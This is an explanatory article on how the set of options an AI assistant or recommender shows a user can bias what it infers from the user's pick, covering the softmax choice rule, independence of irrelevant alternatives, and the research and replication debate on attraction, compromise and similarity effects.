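# How the options an AI offers can distort what it infers from a user's choice

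## What does a system assume when it learns from the option a user picks?

AI assistants, software agents and recommender systems often show people a few options and treat the one they choose as evidence of what they prefer. Economists and psychologists worked out most of the mathematics for this kind of inference decades ago. The inference relies on two easily overlooked assumptions: that the other options on the menu don't affect which of two options a person prefers, and that the system knows which options the person was choosing among.

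Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a simple example. When a task has several reasonable approaches, the underlying model, Claude, can call a tool named AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build applications on the same agent, explains how the tool works. Claude writes one to four questions with two to four options each, and the developer's application displays them to the user. One sample question is about how to format the output, and its options are "Summary" and "Detailed". If the user clicks "Summary", the application returns that label to Claude, which continues the task.

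Presumably this user prefers a summary to a detailed report, but they may not have wanted either. They may have had in mind a table, or a summary with one part written out in full. Anthropic warns developers that "Claude's predefined options won't always cover what users want", and suggests adding an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. In its sample application, the user can ignore the numbered options and type "jquery" or "i don't know". Anthropic leaves the extra choice to the developer, whereas in a similar tool from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, every multiple-choice question has an "Other" option (*ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*).

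### The softmax choice rule

Researchers interpret a choice using utility, a number that stands for how much a person wants an option. Inference would be easy if people always picked the option with the highest utility, but they get distracted, make mistakes and care about things an observer cannot see. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) therefore splits utility into a part the researcher knows, except for some parameters, and a part the researcher treats as random.

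The most common way to turn utilities into probabilities is the softmax choice rule. For a set of options S, the probability that a person picks option i is

P(i | S) = exp(β·u(i)) / [the sum of exp(β·u(j)) over every option j in S]

Here u(i) is the utility of option i, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the option they like best. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches one.

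Economists call this the logit model, and Train (2012), in *Logit*, describes it as by far the easiest and most widely used model of its kind. AI researchers often call a person who follows it "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for it. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available, the softmax rule is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that (the one with maximum entropy). A larger distance corresponds to a smaller β.

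With only two options, the rule reduces to a form known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A picked over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

Only the gap in utility matters. With β = 1, a user choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time if it leads by one unit, and 88% of the time if it leads by two. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, annotators typically see two responses and pick the better one. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers then fit a "reward model", a program that scores responses, so that the annotators' picks are as probable as possible under the softmax rule when the scores are used as utilities.

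### Two hotels

Suppose an assistant is booking a room for someone who has a meeting the next morning. Hotel A costs $220 and is 5 minutes from the meeting. Hotel B costs $140 and is 35 minutes away. Suppose also that the user's utility is linear, so each dollar spent lowers it by one fixed amount and each minute of travel by another. Dividing the amount per minute by the amount per dollar gives the dollar value of a minute to the user, which the assistant is meant to estimate.

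Hotel A costs $80 more and saves 30 minutes. If users in this position split 50/50 between the hotels, the softmax rule implies that the two utilities are equal, so 30 minutes is worth $80, or about $2.67 per minute. For any other split, the estimate also depends on β, which sets how noisy the choices are. A 60/40 split in favor of A implies a higher value per minute. If each $50 of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing a hotel by e (about 2.72), that value is about $3.34.

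An even split could also come about if half the users have an employer who pays and always take A, while the other half pay for themselves and always take B. Then it is possible that none of them values a minute at $2.67. The calculation assumes that users are alike, or that all the picks come from one person who wavers.

An assistant usually has far less to go on than a split, often a single pick. If the user never errs, a pick of A establishes only that a minute is worth at least $2.67 to them. Jeon and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of a very large β, where a pick becomes a constraint: the chosen option has at least as much utility as everything else in the set. When the user sometimes errs, the pick shifts probabilities, and Bayes' rule determines by how much:

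P(preferences | pick, S) ∝ P(pick | preferences, S) × P(preferences)

The last term is the prior, the probability the system gave to those preferences before the pick. The term before it comes from the softmax rule. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system computes the product for every candidate set of preferences and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities that a minute is worth $1 or $4 to this user, and choices are as noisy as in the 60/40 case. At $1 a minute, the time saved is worth $30, which is $50 less than the extra price, and the chance of picking A is 27%. At $4 a minute, the time saved is worth $120, which is $40 more than the extra price, and the chance of picking A is 69%. If the user picks A, the probability of $4 a minute rises from 50% to 69/(69 + 27), or 72%. A second, independent pick of A from the same pair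 would raise it to 87%.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this sort for flights. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each pick. It correctly predicted the user's choice among new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

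Language models did much worse without special training. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, scored 37% after both the first round and the fifth. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models often fall back on simple shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. After training on examples of the Bayesian assistant's guesses, Gemma reached 76%.

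The simulated users in these tests always chose in line with their preferences. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who first stated their preferences and then picked flights. Every system, including the Bayesian assistant, predicted these people's choices less accurately than the simulated users' choices, because people's picks did not always match the preferences they had just stated. The mismatch could reflect inattention, or preferences that are hard to express as ratings of single features. Either way, picks were a less reliable guide to preferences with real people, even though the experimenters knew exactly which options each person saw.

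Claude receives the label "Summary" as text and can act on it without an explicit formula. But if it treats the label as conclusive evidence of what the user wants, it makes the same kind of assumption as the flight assistant, though nobody wrote that assumption down.

### What the rule implies about a third option

Divide the softmax probability of hotel A by that of hotel B. The long sum underneath is the same for both, so it cancels:

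P(A | S) / P(B | S) = exp(β·(u(A) − u(B)))

No other option appears on the right-hand side, so the odds between A and B depend only on their utilities, whether the menu has two hotels or twelve. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) ran further tests on the flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. They point out that the rule therefore predicts mistakes mostly when the best and second-best options are close in utility.

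This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same in every set that contains both. According to Train, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce first derived the formula in 1959 by starting from IIA. Anyone who fits a softmax rule with one fixed utility per option also assumes IIA.

Xu and colleagues use a small example to argue that people's choices between texts violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A system guesses a person's favorite pet, and half of the population prefers dogs while the other half prefers cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly. Suppose the system also offers "feline", which means the same as "cat". With three equal utilities, the softmax rule predicts a third of the picks for each word, as if only a third of the population preferred dogs. More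 plausibly, "dog" keeps its half and the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", a quarter for each. Adding "feline" then changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA rules out.

A weaker property, regularity, survives in this example. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, trace it to Block and Marschak in 1960. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of picking one that was already there. "Cat" lost picks when "feline" arrived and "dog" stayed where it was, so nothing gained. The softmax rule satisfies both properties, but people can violate IIA and still satisfy regularity. Some invented results for the hotels, after the assistant adds a hotel C, make the difference concrete:

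| Picks for A | Picks for B | Picks for C | Odds of A against B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | not offered | 1:1 | starting point | starting point |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 1:1 | holds | holds |
| 45% | 30% | 25% | 3:2 | fails | holds |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2:1 | fails | fails |

The last row is the hardest to explain away. If each person has fixed utilities and picks the best of everything on offer, a new option can only draw people away from the old ones. A mixed crowd of such people therefore cannot violate regularity, although it can violate IIA, as the pet lovers do. If more people choose A once C is added, either some people have come to see A or B differently, or they have stopped weighing everything on offer. Experimenters have reported such gains in studies of context effects, where people's relative preference between two options depends on what else is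 offered.

### Which set goes into the formula?

The formula needs a set S, and a system can easily use the wrong one. The offered set consists of the options the system showed the user. The considered set consists of the options the user noticed and weighed before picking. The assumed set consists of the options the system assumes the user was choosing among when it makes its inference.

The offered set, the considered set and the assumed set can all differ. Suppose the assistant lists hotels A, B and C on a phone, and the user never scrolls down to C. The offered set has three hotels and the considered set has two. If the system takes its own list as the assumed set, it treats C as a hotel the user looked at and turned down. The considered set can also include options that aren't on the menu, such as a friend's spare room. With AskUserQuestion, the application returns the original questions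 along with the answers, so there is a full record of the offered set, but the record doesn't show which options the user read. If the user had an unlisted option in mind, such as "jquery", the record shows it only if they typed it instead of clicking the nearest listed option.

Jeon and colleagues distinguish explicit sets of options, such as two robot movements that a person sees and compares, from implicit ones, such as all the movements the person could have demonstrated. They call an implicit set risky because the system does not observe it and may get it wrong. Showing people a menu removes part of this risk, but only if they look at the options.

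Two main kinds of error follow. In one, the system has the right set of options, but the utilities change with the set. The softmax rule gives hotel A a single utility, u(A), whatever else is on the list. If the presence of C makes A look like a better deal, A has no single utility. A system that observed the 60/30/10 result would conclude that a minute is worth well over $2.67, but without C the same users would split evenly, which implies exactly $2.67.

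A system can also draw the wrong conclusion when the utilities stay the same but the denominator of the choice formula contains the wrong options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they did not notice the cheap packet. Including the cheap packet in the denominator lowers the probability of the observed pick most under preferences that would have made that packet attractive, so the system moves away from those preferences and concludes that the shopper does not care much about price. The extra option would do no harm if it lowered that probability by the same factor under every candidate set of preferences.

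The two errors can look identical in a log of picks. Caliari and Petri study a model in which a person first narrows the menu to a smaller set and then follows the softmax rule within it. For example, a user might consider both A and B when those are the only hotels, and pick A half the time. When C is added, the user rules out B at a glance, compares A with C, and picks A 80% of the time. Adding C has raised A's share by 30 percentage points, which violates regularity even though no utility has changed.

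## How can an extra option change which of the others people pick?

Experimenters have found three main patterns: the attraction effect, the compromise effect and the similarity effect. Most of their studies describe each option by two attributes, so every option can be plotted as a point on a chart. For example, hotels A ($220, 5 minutes from the meeting) and B ($140, 35 minutes) can be plotted by price and travel time. How adding a third hotel changes the split between people choosing A and B depends on where it lies on the chart.

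| Added hotel | Price | Travel time | Position | Effect | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $240 | 10 minutes | Slightly worse than A on both attributes | Attraction | Toward A |
| E | $60 | 65 minutes | Cheaper and farther away than both, which puts B in the middle | Compromise | Toward B |
| S | $212 | 8 minutes | Close to A and about as good | Similarity | Toward B |

Hotel A "dominates" hotel D, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Hotel B does not dominate D, because D is much closer to the meeting. Hardly anyone who sees all three hotels should book D, and if the softmax rule is right, A and B each lose the same fraction of their picks to it. The attraction effect is a shift in choices toward A when D is added. Researchers call D the decoy, A the target and B the competitor.

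Hotel E is a reasonable choice for someone on a tight budget. It is $80 cheaper than B and 30 minutes farther away, and B differs from A by the same amounts, so someone who values their time at $2.67 a minute would find all three equally good. Adding E makes B the middle option, which raises B's share of picks relative to A's. This is the compromise effect. Hotel S is nearly a copy of A and takes most of its picks from A, which also raises B's share relative to A's. This is the similarity effect, and the pet lovers who split their picks between "cat" and "feline" are an example.

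All three effects violate IIA, because each changes the odds of A against B. The similarity effect need not violate regularity, as the pet example showed. The attraction effect usually does, because D gets so few picks that any sizeable shift toward A raises A above its original share. The compromise effect may or may not violate regularity, because E takes some picks from B but also makes B look like a sensible middle course. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of this research, lists the compromise effect as a violation of IIA only.

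### The first experiments

The psychologist Amos Tversky tested the similarity effect in 1972. His participants chose among dot patterns, gambles and college applicants, according to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*. In *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), Trueblood, Brown and colleagues report that the effect appeared in all eight people who chose among gambles, six of the eight who chose among applicants, and only three of the eight who chose among dot patterns.

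Tversky explained the effect with a theory called elimination by aspects. A person thinks of one feature at random, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose a user is equally likely to think first about being near the meeting or about paying under $150. With only A and B on offer, each gets 50% of the picks. When S is added, a user who thinks first about distance drops B but still has to choose between A and S. A and S therefore get 25% each, and B keeps its 50%. The theory predicts a similarity effect wherever two options share the features that set them apart from the rest.

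A group of people whose tastes are stable but differ from person to person, like the pet lovers, would produce the same numbers. Economists model such groups with the "mixed logit", a version of the softmax rule in which each person has their own weights for price, travel time and so on. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that the weights in Tversky's theory vary from moment to moment within one person, while those in the mixed logit vary between people.

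Neither theory allows an added option to raise another option's share, a restriction called regularity. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) quote this remark in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* and report a counterexample. They suspected that regularity had survived because earlier tests left out dominated options. The options added in those tests were good enough to be picked often, which could have hidden any increase they caused in another option's share.

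Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and TV sets. In one of the beer problems, the target was a $1.80 six-pack with a quality rating of 50, and the competitor was a $2.60 six-pack rated 70. One possible decoy was a $1.80 six-pack rated 40, which was lower in quality than the target at the same price, but cheaper than the competitor. Other students saw a decoy that favored the competitor.

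Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The students picked the decoys only about 2% of the time. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students made the same choices again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to students who repeated their earlier answers.

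Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, ran a similar test on 372 marketing students. One beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and the other cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Different students saw different menus:

| Menu | $1.90 beer | $2.80 beer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two beers alone | 31% | 69% | not offered |
| With a $2.20 beer rated 65 | 43% | 55% | about 2% |
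| With a $3.10 beer rated 75 | 19% | 77% | about 4% |

Each beer's share rose above its starting point when it dominated the decoy, so regularity fails for both beers. These students would seem to care more about price to an observer who saw only the second menu than to one who saw only the third.

Simonson also predicted and then found the compromise effect, in which people pick an option more often when it is in the middle of the menu. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle. A $299 television got 23% of the picks when it was the cheapest of three sets, and 48% when a $146 set replaced one of the more expensive ones, so that the $299 set was in the middle.

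In the clearest example, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. The questionnaire also listed a third battery that was out of stock. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk of corrosion, 66% of students chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% did. Nobody could choose the third battery, so it could not draw students away from the battery most like it. It affected the result only by changing which of the other two was the middle option.

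These choices all depend on what a person wants, but Trueblood and colleagues looked for the same effects in a task with a correct answer. Students saw three rectangles at a time and had to say which had the largest area. Height and width replaced price and quality, and the two main rectangles had equal areas. Adding a slightly smaller decoy with a similar height and width to one of them, the target, made students more likely to pick the target. The effect was strongest when the decoy was worse only on the target's weaker attribute, which was also the kind of decoy that had worked best for Huber and colleagues. The similarity effect appeared too, in 69% of participants.

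Trueblood and colleagues count the compromise effect as a third success, but the evidence for it was borderline (p = .054). In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) say that no study with rectangles has reported a significant compromise effect. The other two effects still occur where brands, budgets and personal taste play no role, which counts against any explanation that applies only to shoppers.

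### A pick that is easy to justify

Simonson's explanation is that people who are torn between options look for reasons. A user who cannot decide whether 30 minutes is worth $80 has no strong argument for A or B. Adding D gives the user a reason to pick A, which is cheaper and closer than D however much the user values time. This doesn't show that A is better than B, but it can still break the tie.

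Some of Simonson's participants thought aloud while they chose. One was choosing among three supermarkets. The first was nearby but had little variety, the second was farther away but had more, and the third was closer than the second and had more variety than it. The participant had earlier rated the importance of distance at 10 out of 10 and that of variety at 4, and began by choosing the nearest store. They then noticed that the third store was better than the second in both respects, and switched to it.

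If people choose based on reasons, the effect should be larger when they expect to defend their choice. Simonson told some of the students that a booklet would list their choices by name and that classmates would evaluate them. He promised the rest confidentiality. Replacing a decoy that the rival product dominated with one that the target product dominated raised the target's share by an average of 17 percentage points more among the students who expected to be evaluated. The compromise effect barely changed in this experiment (2.6 points), although a pilot study with 147 students had found it to be stronger when students expected evaluation.

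A separate group of 100 students judged how classmates would react to each choice. They expected less criticism of an option that dominated another, and thought it would be easier to defend. They also expected less criticism of middle options, but didn't think these would be easier to defend. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy". So the account fits the attraction effect better than the compromise effect it originally predicted.

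The account also implies that an extra option should have little effect on people with firm priorities. Someone who cares only about travel time picks A from every menu that contains it, unless the menu also has a closer hotel. The think-aloud records fit this, though they come from only 21 people. Participants who picked a dominating option without first saying that one attribute mattered more talked for longer and more often called the decision difficult.

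Social pressure cannot fully explain the attraction effect, because the effect also appeared among the students who were promised confidentiality. Simonson replies that people also want to justify their choices to themselves. This reply is harder to extend to other species, and Spektor and colleagues cite reports of context effects in honey bees, frogs and slime mold.

Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, propose a version that doesn't require an audience, in which people look for dominance because it simplifies the task. If so, the effect should depend on whether people notice the dominance. Huber and colleagues' results fit this only in part. Decoys worse than the target on both attributes raised its share by 8 points, compared with 13 for decoys worse only on its weaker attribute, perhaps because dominance is harder to spot when two numbers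 differ. But decoys worse only on the target's stronger attribute raised its share by just 4 points, even though the dominance is just as easy to see.

### Attribute weights that shift with the range on offer

Another explanation is that people judge a difference by comparing it with the range of values among the options. With only A and B, prices run from $140 to $220, so the $80 difference between them is the entire range. Adding D at $240 widens the range to $100, and the same $80 is now only 80% of it. A costs more than B, so A benefits if the $80 difference now seems smaller.

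If this account is right, the decoy should help the target most when it stretches the range of the attribute on which the target is weak, and it should help more as it gets worse. For example, if D cost $340, the difference between A and B would be only 40% of the price range.

Huber and colleagues tested both predictions. As predicted, the decoys that stretched the range on the target's weaker attribute were the most effective, but stretching it further made no difference. For example, a $1.80 beer rated 40 is a moderate decoy, and one rated 30 is an extreme decoy. Across all the products, each type raised the target's share by 13 points. Huber and colleagues conclude that a simple range explanation is not enough.

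They also tested whether people give more weight to an attribute when the menu shows more distinct values of it. A $2.20 decoy adds a third price between $1.80 and $2.60, which might draw attention to price and so favor the cheaper beer. Decoys of this kind produced the 4-point gain, which was not statistically significant.

The range account is attractive in practice because it doesn't require the added option to be dominated. Huber and colleagues imagine a shop that sells camel-hair jackets at $100 and $150, where few people buy the more expensive one. The owner adds a jacket at $250. The new jacket may well be better, so the $150 jacket doesn't dominate it, but the $50 difference between the first two now looks small. They offer this as a hypothetical case to test in a real shop. It is close to a compromise effect.

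### Comparisons that add up over time

Suppose a user compares the hotels two at a time, one attribute at a time, and counts the wins. With only A and B, each wins once, A on travel time and B on price. When D is added, A beats it on both attributes, while B beats it on price but loses on travel time. A now has three wins, B has two and D has one, so the decoy has broken the tie. Huber and colleagues suggested a tally like this as one possible cause of the attraction effect. It doesn't explain the compromise effect, because if the third hotel is E instead of D, every hotel gets two wins.

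Tversky and Simonson dealt with this in 1993 by counting the size of each advantage and disadvantage. They scored an option against a rival by dividing its total advantage by the sum of its total advantage and total disadvantage. Disadvantages are magnified in this calculation, large ones by a larger factor. This is a form of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

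In this example, $80 or 30 minutes is one step, a one-step disadvantage counts as 2, and a two-step disadvantage counts as 6. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Hotel B is one step from both neighbors, so it scores 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, against each, and 0.67 in total. Hotel A also scores 0.33 against B. Against E it has a two-step advantage and a two-step disadvantage, so it scores 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. Its total is 0.58, and so is E's. B scores highest because it has no two-step disadvantage. An option that dominates a decoy does even better, scoring 1 against it because it has no disadvantage in that comparison.

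This theory predicts the strongest compromise effects when the extremes are far apart. But it gets the similarity effect wrong, as Rieskamp and colleagues prove in an appendix. Elimination by aspects cannot produce the compromise effect. Only two of the theories they review account for all three effects, and in both, preferences build up over time.

The older of the two is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993. Each option has a running preference score. From one moment to the next, hotel A's score changes as follows:

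new score of A = s × (old score of A) + (A's appeal at this moment) − [the sum of c × (old score) over the other hotels]

The number s determines how much of the old score carries over. A's momentary appeal depends on whether the user is attending to price or travel time, and attention keeps switching between the two. Through the last term, the hotels lower each other's scores. This effect is strongest between similar hotels, because c is larger for pairs that are close together on the chart. The user picks the first hotel whose score crosses a threshold.

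The similarity effect comes from the user's attention switching between travel time and price. When the user thinks about travel time, A and S both become more attractive and split the resulting picks, whereas only B becomes more attractive when the user thinks about price.

The attraction effect comes from the competition term. D is the most expensive hotel and only the second closest, so its score tends to fall below zero. If D's score is −5 and c is 0.1 for the pair A and D, the formula subtracts −0.5 from A's score, which adds 0.5. A gets an increase like this at every moment while D's score is below zero. B is far from D on the chart, so c for that pair is close to zero and B gains almost nothing.

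The compromise effect is less intuitive. The middle hotel, B, competes strongly with both A and E, which barely compete with each other. When B is behind, A and E are therefore often ahead at the same time and split the picks, but when B leads, it doesn't have to share them.

Marius Usher and James McClelland's later theory, the leaky competing accumulator, keeps the idea of switching attention but explains the attraction and compromise effects by loss aversion. The rectangle experiments are a problem for this explanation because it is hard to say what a person would lose by choosing a narrow rectangle over a wide one.

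In decision field theory, the competition between options takes time to build up, so the attraction and compromise effects should be weak in hurried choices and grow as people deliberate. If people instead used a quick rule of thumb when a third option appeared, time pressure should make the effects larger.

The evidence mostly favors decision field theory here. In the studies that Spektor and colleagues review, tight deadlines weakened the attraction and compromise effects, while the similarity effect appeared even when people had only a quarter of a second. People who show the attraction effect also tend to show the compromise effect but not the similarity effect.

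The fit is worse when people decide how long to take. Across eight experiments, the attraction effect reversed in the fastest choices, and the similarity effect reversed in slower ones. Some of the effects also reverse when an experimenter swaps the rows and columns of a table, and the formula above has no term for how the options are laid out.

### When it is reasonable to let the menu influence a choice

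The accounts so far treat context effects as by-products of how people think, but people may also learn something useful from the menu. Huber and colleagues raise a simple version of this idea. A student who assumes that every beer on the list has buyers may infer from a $1.80 beer rated 40 that plenty of people care more about price than quality. If the student wants to choose what others would choose, that is a reason to pick the $1.80 beer rated 50. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested this explanation with beer, cars and TV sets and found support for it. The decoy's perceived popularity was one of seven factors that together explained much of the variation in the effect. Others included how much people knew about the product and how similar the decoy was to the target.

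In 2008 the economist Emir Kamenica made a more general argument, using a model where customers who know less than the seller learn from the range of products on sale. A visitor to a strange city may not know whether 35 minutes is a long way to travel to a meeting. If an assistant lists hotels 5, 35 and 65 minutes away, the visitor can guess that 35 minutes is fairly ordinary. If they also think of themselves as a typical traveler, the middle hotel is a reasonable choice. They would learn something different from a list of hotels 5, 10 and 35 minutes away, and might well choose differently even though they still care about the same things.

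On this account, the effects should be strongest when people know little about the product and believe that whoever wrote the menu knows more. They should disappear when people already know what is normal or think the options were chosen at random.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that people draw information from the menu. Simonson describes an experiment by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart in which fuller explanations of what the attribute values meant made the attraction effect smaller but did not remove it. Information from the menu cannot explain everything, though. Simonson's own questionnaires gave the full market range of each attribute. Students who chose among calculators with 16, 24 and 32 functions could see that the market range was 6 to 98, so they could learn little about what was normal from the three on offer, but the compromise effect still appeared. The attraction effect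 also appears when people choose among gambles that they then play for real money, where the dollar amounts and percentages need no interpretation.

In 2016 the cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and colleagues argued that even someone who learns nothing about the market from the menu should sometimes let a decoy affect their choice. They reasoned that people cannot calculate an option's overall worth exactly, but can more easily make simple comparisons, such as which of two hotels is cheaper. These comparisons contain information that a rough estimate of overall worth misses.

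To see why, take an extreme case where each hotel's worth to the user is a random number between 0 and 100, and the user has no idea how to trade off money against time. With only A and B to go on, the best guess for each is 50. Now the user sees D and notices that A beats it on both attributes. That makes A the better of two random draws, which is worth about 67 on average. B's expected worth is still 50, so a user who wants the best hotel should pick A.

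In less extreme cases, the user has a rough estimate of each hotel's worth and combines it with the comparisons. Howes and colleagues showed that the choice with the highest expected value can then depend on the other options, and they derived all three effects in this way. The attraction effect should be large when people find it hard to weigh the attributes against each other, and it should vanish for someone who can weigh them exactly. The account's prediction about time is less clear. If deliberation makes people's estimates more precise, more time should shrink the effect, but in the experiments with deadlines the effect grew when people had more time. They may have spent the extra time on more comparisons.

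The calculation also assumes that D was drawn at random, which is why beating D is evidence in A's favor. If someone had instead added D as a slightly worse version of hotel A, A would beat it however good or bad A was. Beating D would then be no evidence of A's quality, and the best guess for A's worth would go back to 50.

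## How large and reliable are these effects?

For about thirty years, researchers and popular writers treated the attraction effect as large and reliable. Dan Ariely devoted most of the opening chapter of his bestseller *Predictably Irrational* to it, and reported that a decoy raised the target's share among his business students from 32% to 84%. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) failed to replicate that result and concluded that the effect rarely appears unless every attribute of every option is presented as a number.

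### Decoys without numbers

Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. In 19 of them, people could see, taste or recognize at least one feature of the options instead of reading a rating for it. One group chose between a hotel room with average decor for $120 and a room with very nice decor for $180, both shown in photographs. The decoy was a slightly less nice room, also for $180. Adding it should have raised the very nice room's share, but that share fell from 70% to 67%.

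None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect, and the one significant shift was in the opposite direction. Volvic water's share of choices against a rival brand fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water".

Real products differ in many ways from products described by ratings, so Frederick and colleagues also kept the options the same and changed only how they displayed one attribute. In two studies, people chose between a safe gamble and a risky one. Some read the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. In a third study, people chose between televisions, with picture quality shown either as a rating or through the sharpness of a photograph.

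| Target | Display | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble for $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Gamble for $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gamble for $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Gamble for $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The large drop from 53% to 35% came from only 120 people and was not quite statistically significant. It did not reappear when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 people online. The attraction effect with ratings did reappear, after they adjusted for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

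Frederick and colleagues tested whether the attraction effect was missing with wheels because people didn't know the probabilities. They asked some people to estimate the probabilities before choosing. The average estimates were 71% for a true 73% and exactly right for 28%, but there was still no attraction effect. The effect seems to require people to compare the options as numbers, not just to know the numbers.

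In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product. They got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effects substantially smaller.

These results are only partly reassuring for AI assistants. Frederick and colleagues found a significant effect in four of five tests of the all-number format, which an assistant uses when it lists hotels by price and travel time but not when it offers two drafts of an email.

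### Can the attraction effect be refuted?

Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the attraction effect in 1982, have replied that it needs certain conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath and colleagues, 2025) lists them. People must not strongly prefer either the target or the competitor, and they must be able to see that the target dominates the decoy. They should also weigh the attributes in similar ways, and neither strongly like nor strongly dislike the decoy.

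Some of the failures clearly did not meet these conditions. One of Frederick and colleagues' decoys was a moldy orange, which may well put people off oranges. In a review of the marketing literature, *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) accepts this defense and adds that the critics' studies did not make people pay for what they chose.

Researchers can check most of these conditions before an experiment, which makes it harder to use them afterward to explain away any failure. They can measure how people split without the decoy, and offer the target and the decoy as a pair to see whether people notice which is better.

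Two results pass such checks reasonably well and still count against the effect. In the wheel studies, only one person out of more than 300 picked the decoy, so people evidently saw that it was worse. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues found an effect of zero for choices between movies, in a test that met all of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions, according to Rath and colleagues. The broad claim that adding a dominated option makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it is therefore refutable and looks false, but a narrower claim about options described in numbers has not been refuted.

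The condition about strong preferences is the hardest to check. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that the literature has studied only people who are close to indifferent between the options. But a group can split evenly even if no one in it is indifferent, like the travelers whose choice of hotel depends on who pays, and a decoy may not change any of their choices. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how strongly each person prefers one option.

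### Relative and absolute share

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain. An option's absolute choice share is its share of all picks. The target's relative choice share is its share of the picks that went to the target or the competitor.

In the earlier case, adding hotel C cut A's picks from 50% to 45% and B's from 50% to 30%. A's share of all picks fell by 5 points, but its relative share, counting only picks of A or B, rose from 50% to 60% (45 out of 75).

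Relative share matters more for inferring preferences because it determines the odds between A and B. If choices were as noisy as before, an assistant using the softmax rule would raise its estimate of the value of a minute from $2.67 to $3.34, even though fewer people picked A.

*Where are the context effects?*, by Cai and Pleskac, is a meta-analysis of 29,538 observations from 23 papers. The attraction, compromise and similarity effects all changed relative share robustly, but the attraction and compromise effects changed absolute share only weakly. The change in odds that makes a softmax model's inferences wrong is therefore more dependable than an increase in how often people pick an option after a worse one is added to the menu.

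A 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys caused violations of IIA throughout, but caused violations of regularity only when they favored the higher-quality brand. Decoys also took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. If the same holds for the options an assistant offers, the assistant would tend to overestimate how much people care about quality, even if decoys favored higher- and lower-quality options equally often.

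The critics looked at absolute share, which could have hidden an effect. Their significance tests were also deliberately cautious. When the target gained, Frederick and colleagues counted everyone who picked the decoy as having picked the competitor. In the hotel study, 13% picked the decoy, and the very nice room's relative share (its share among people who didn't pick the decoy) rose from 70% to 77%. But with only 129 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Across all 19 studies, the target's relative share fell more often than it rose.

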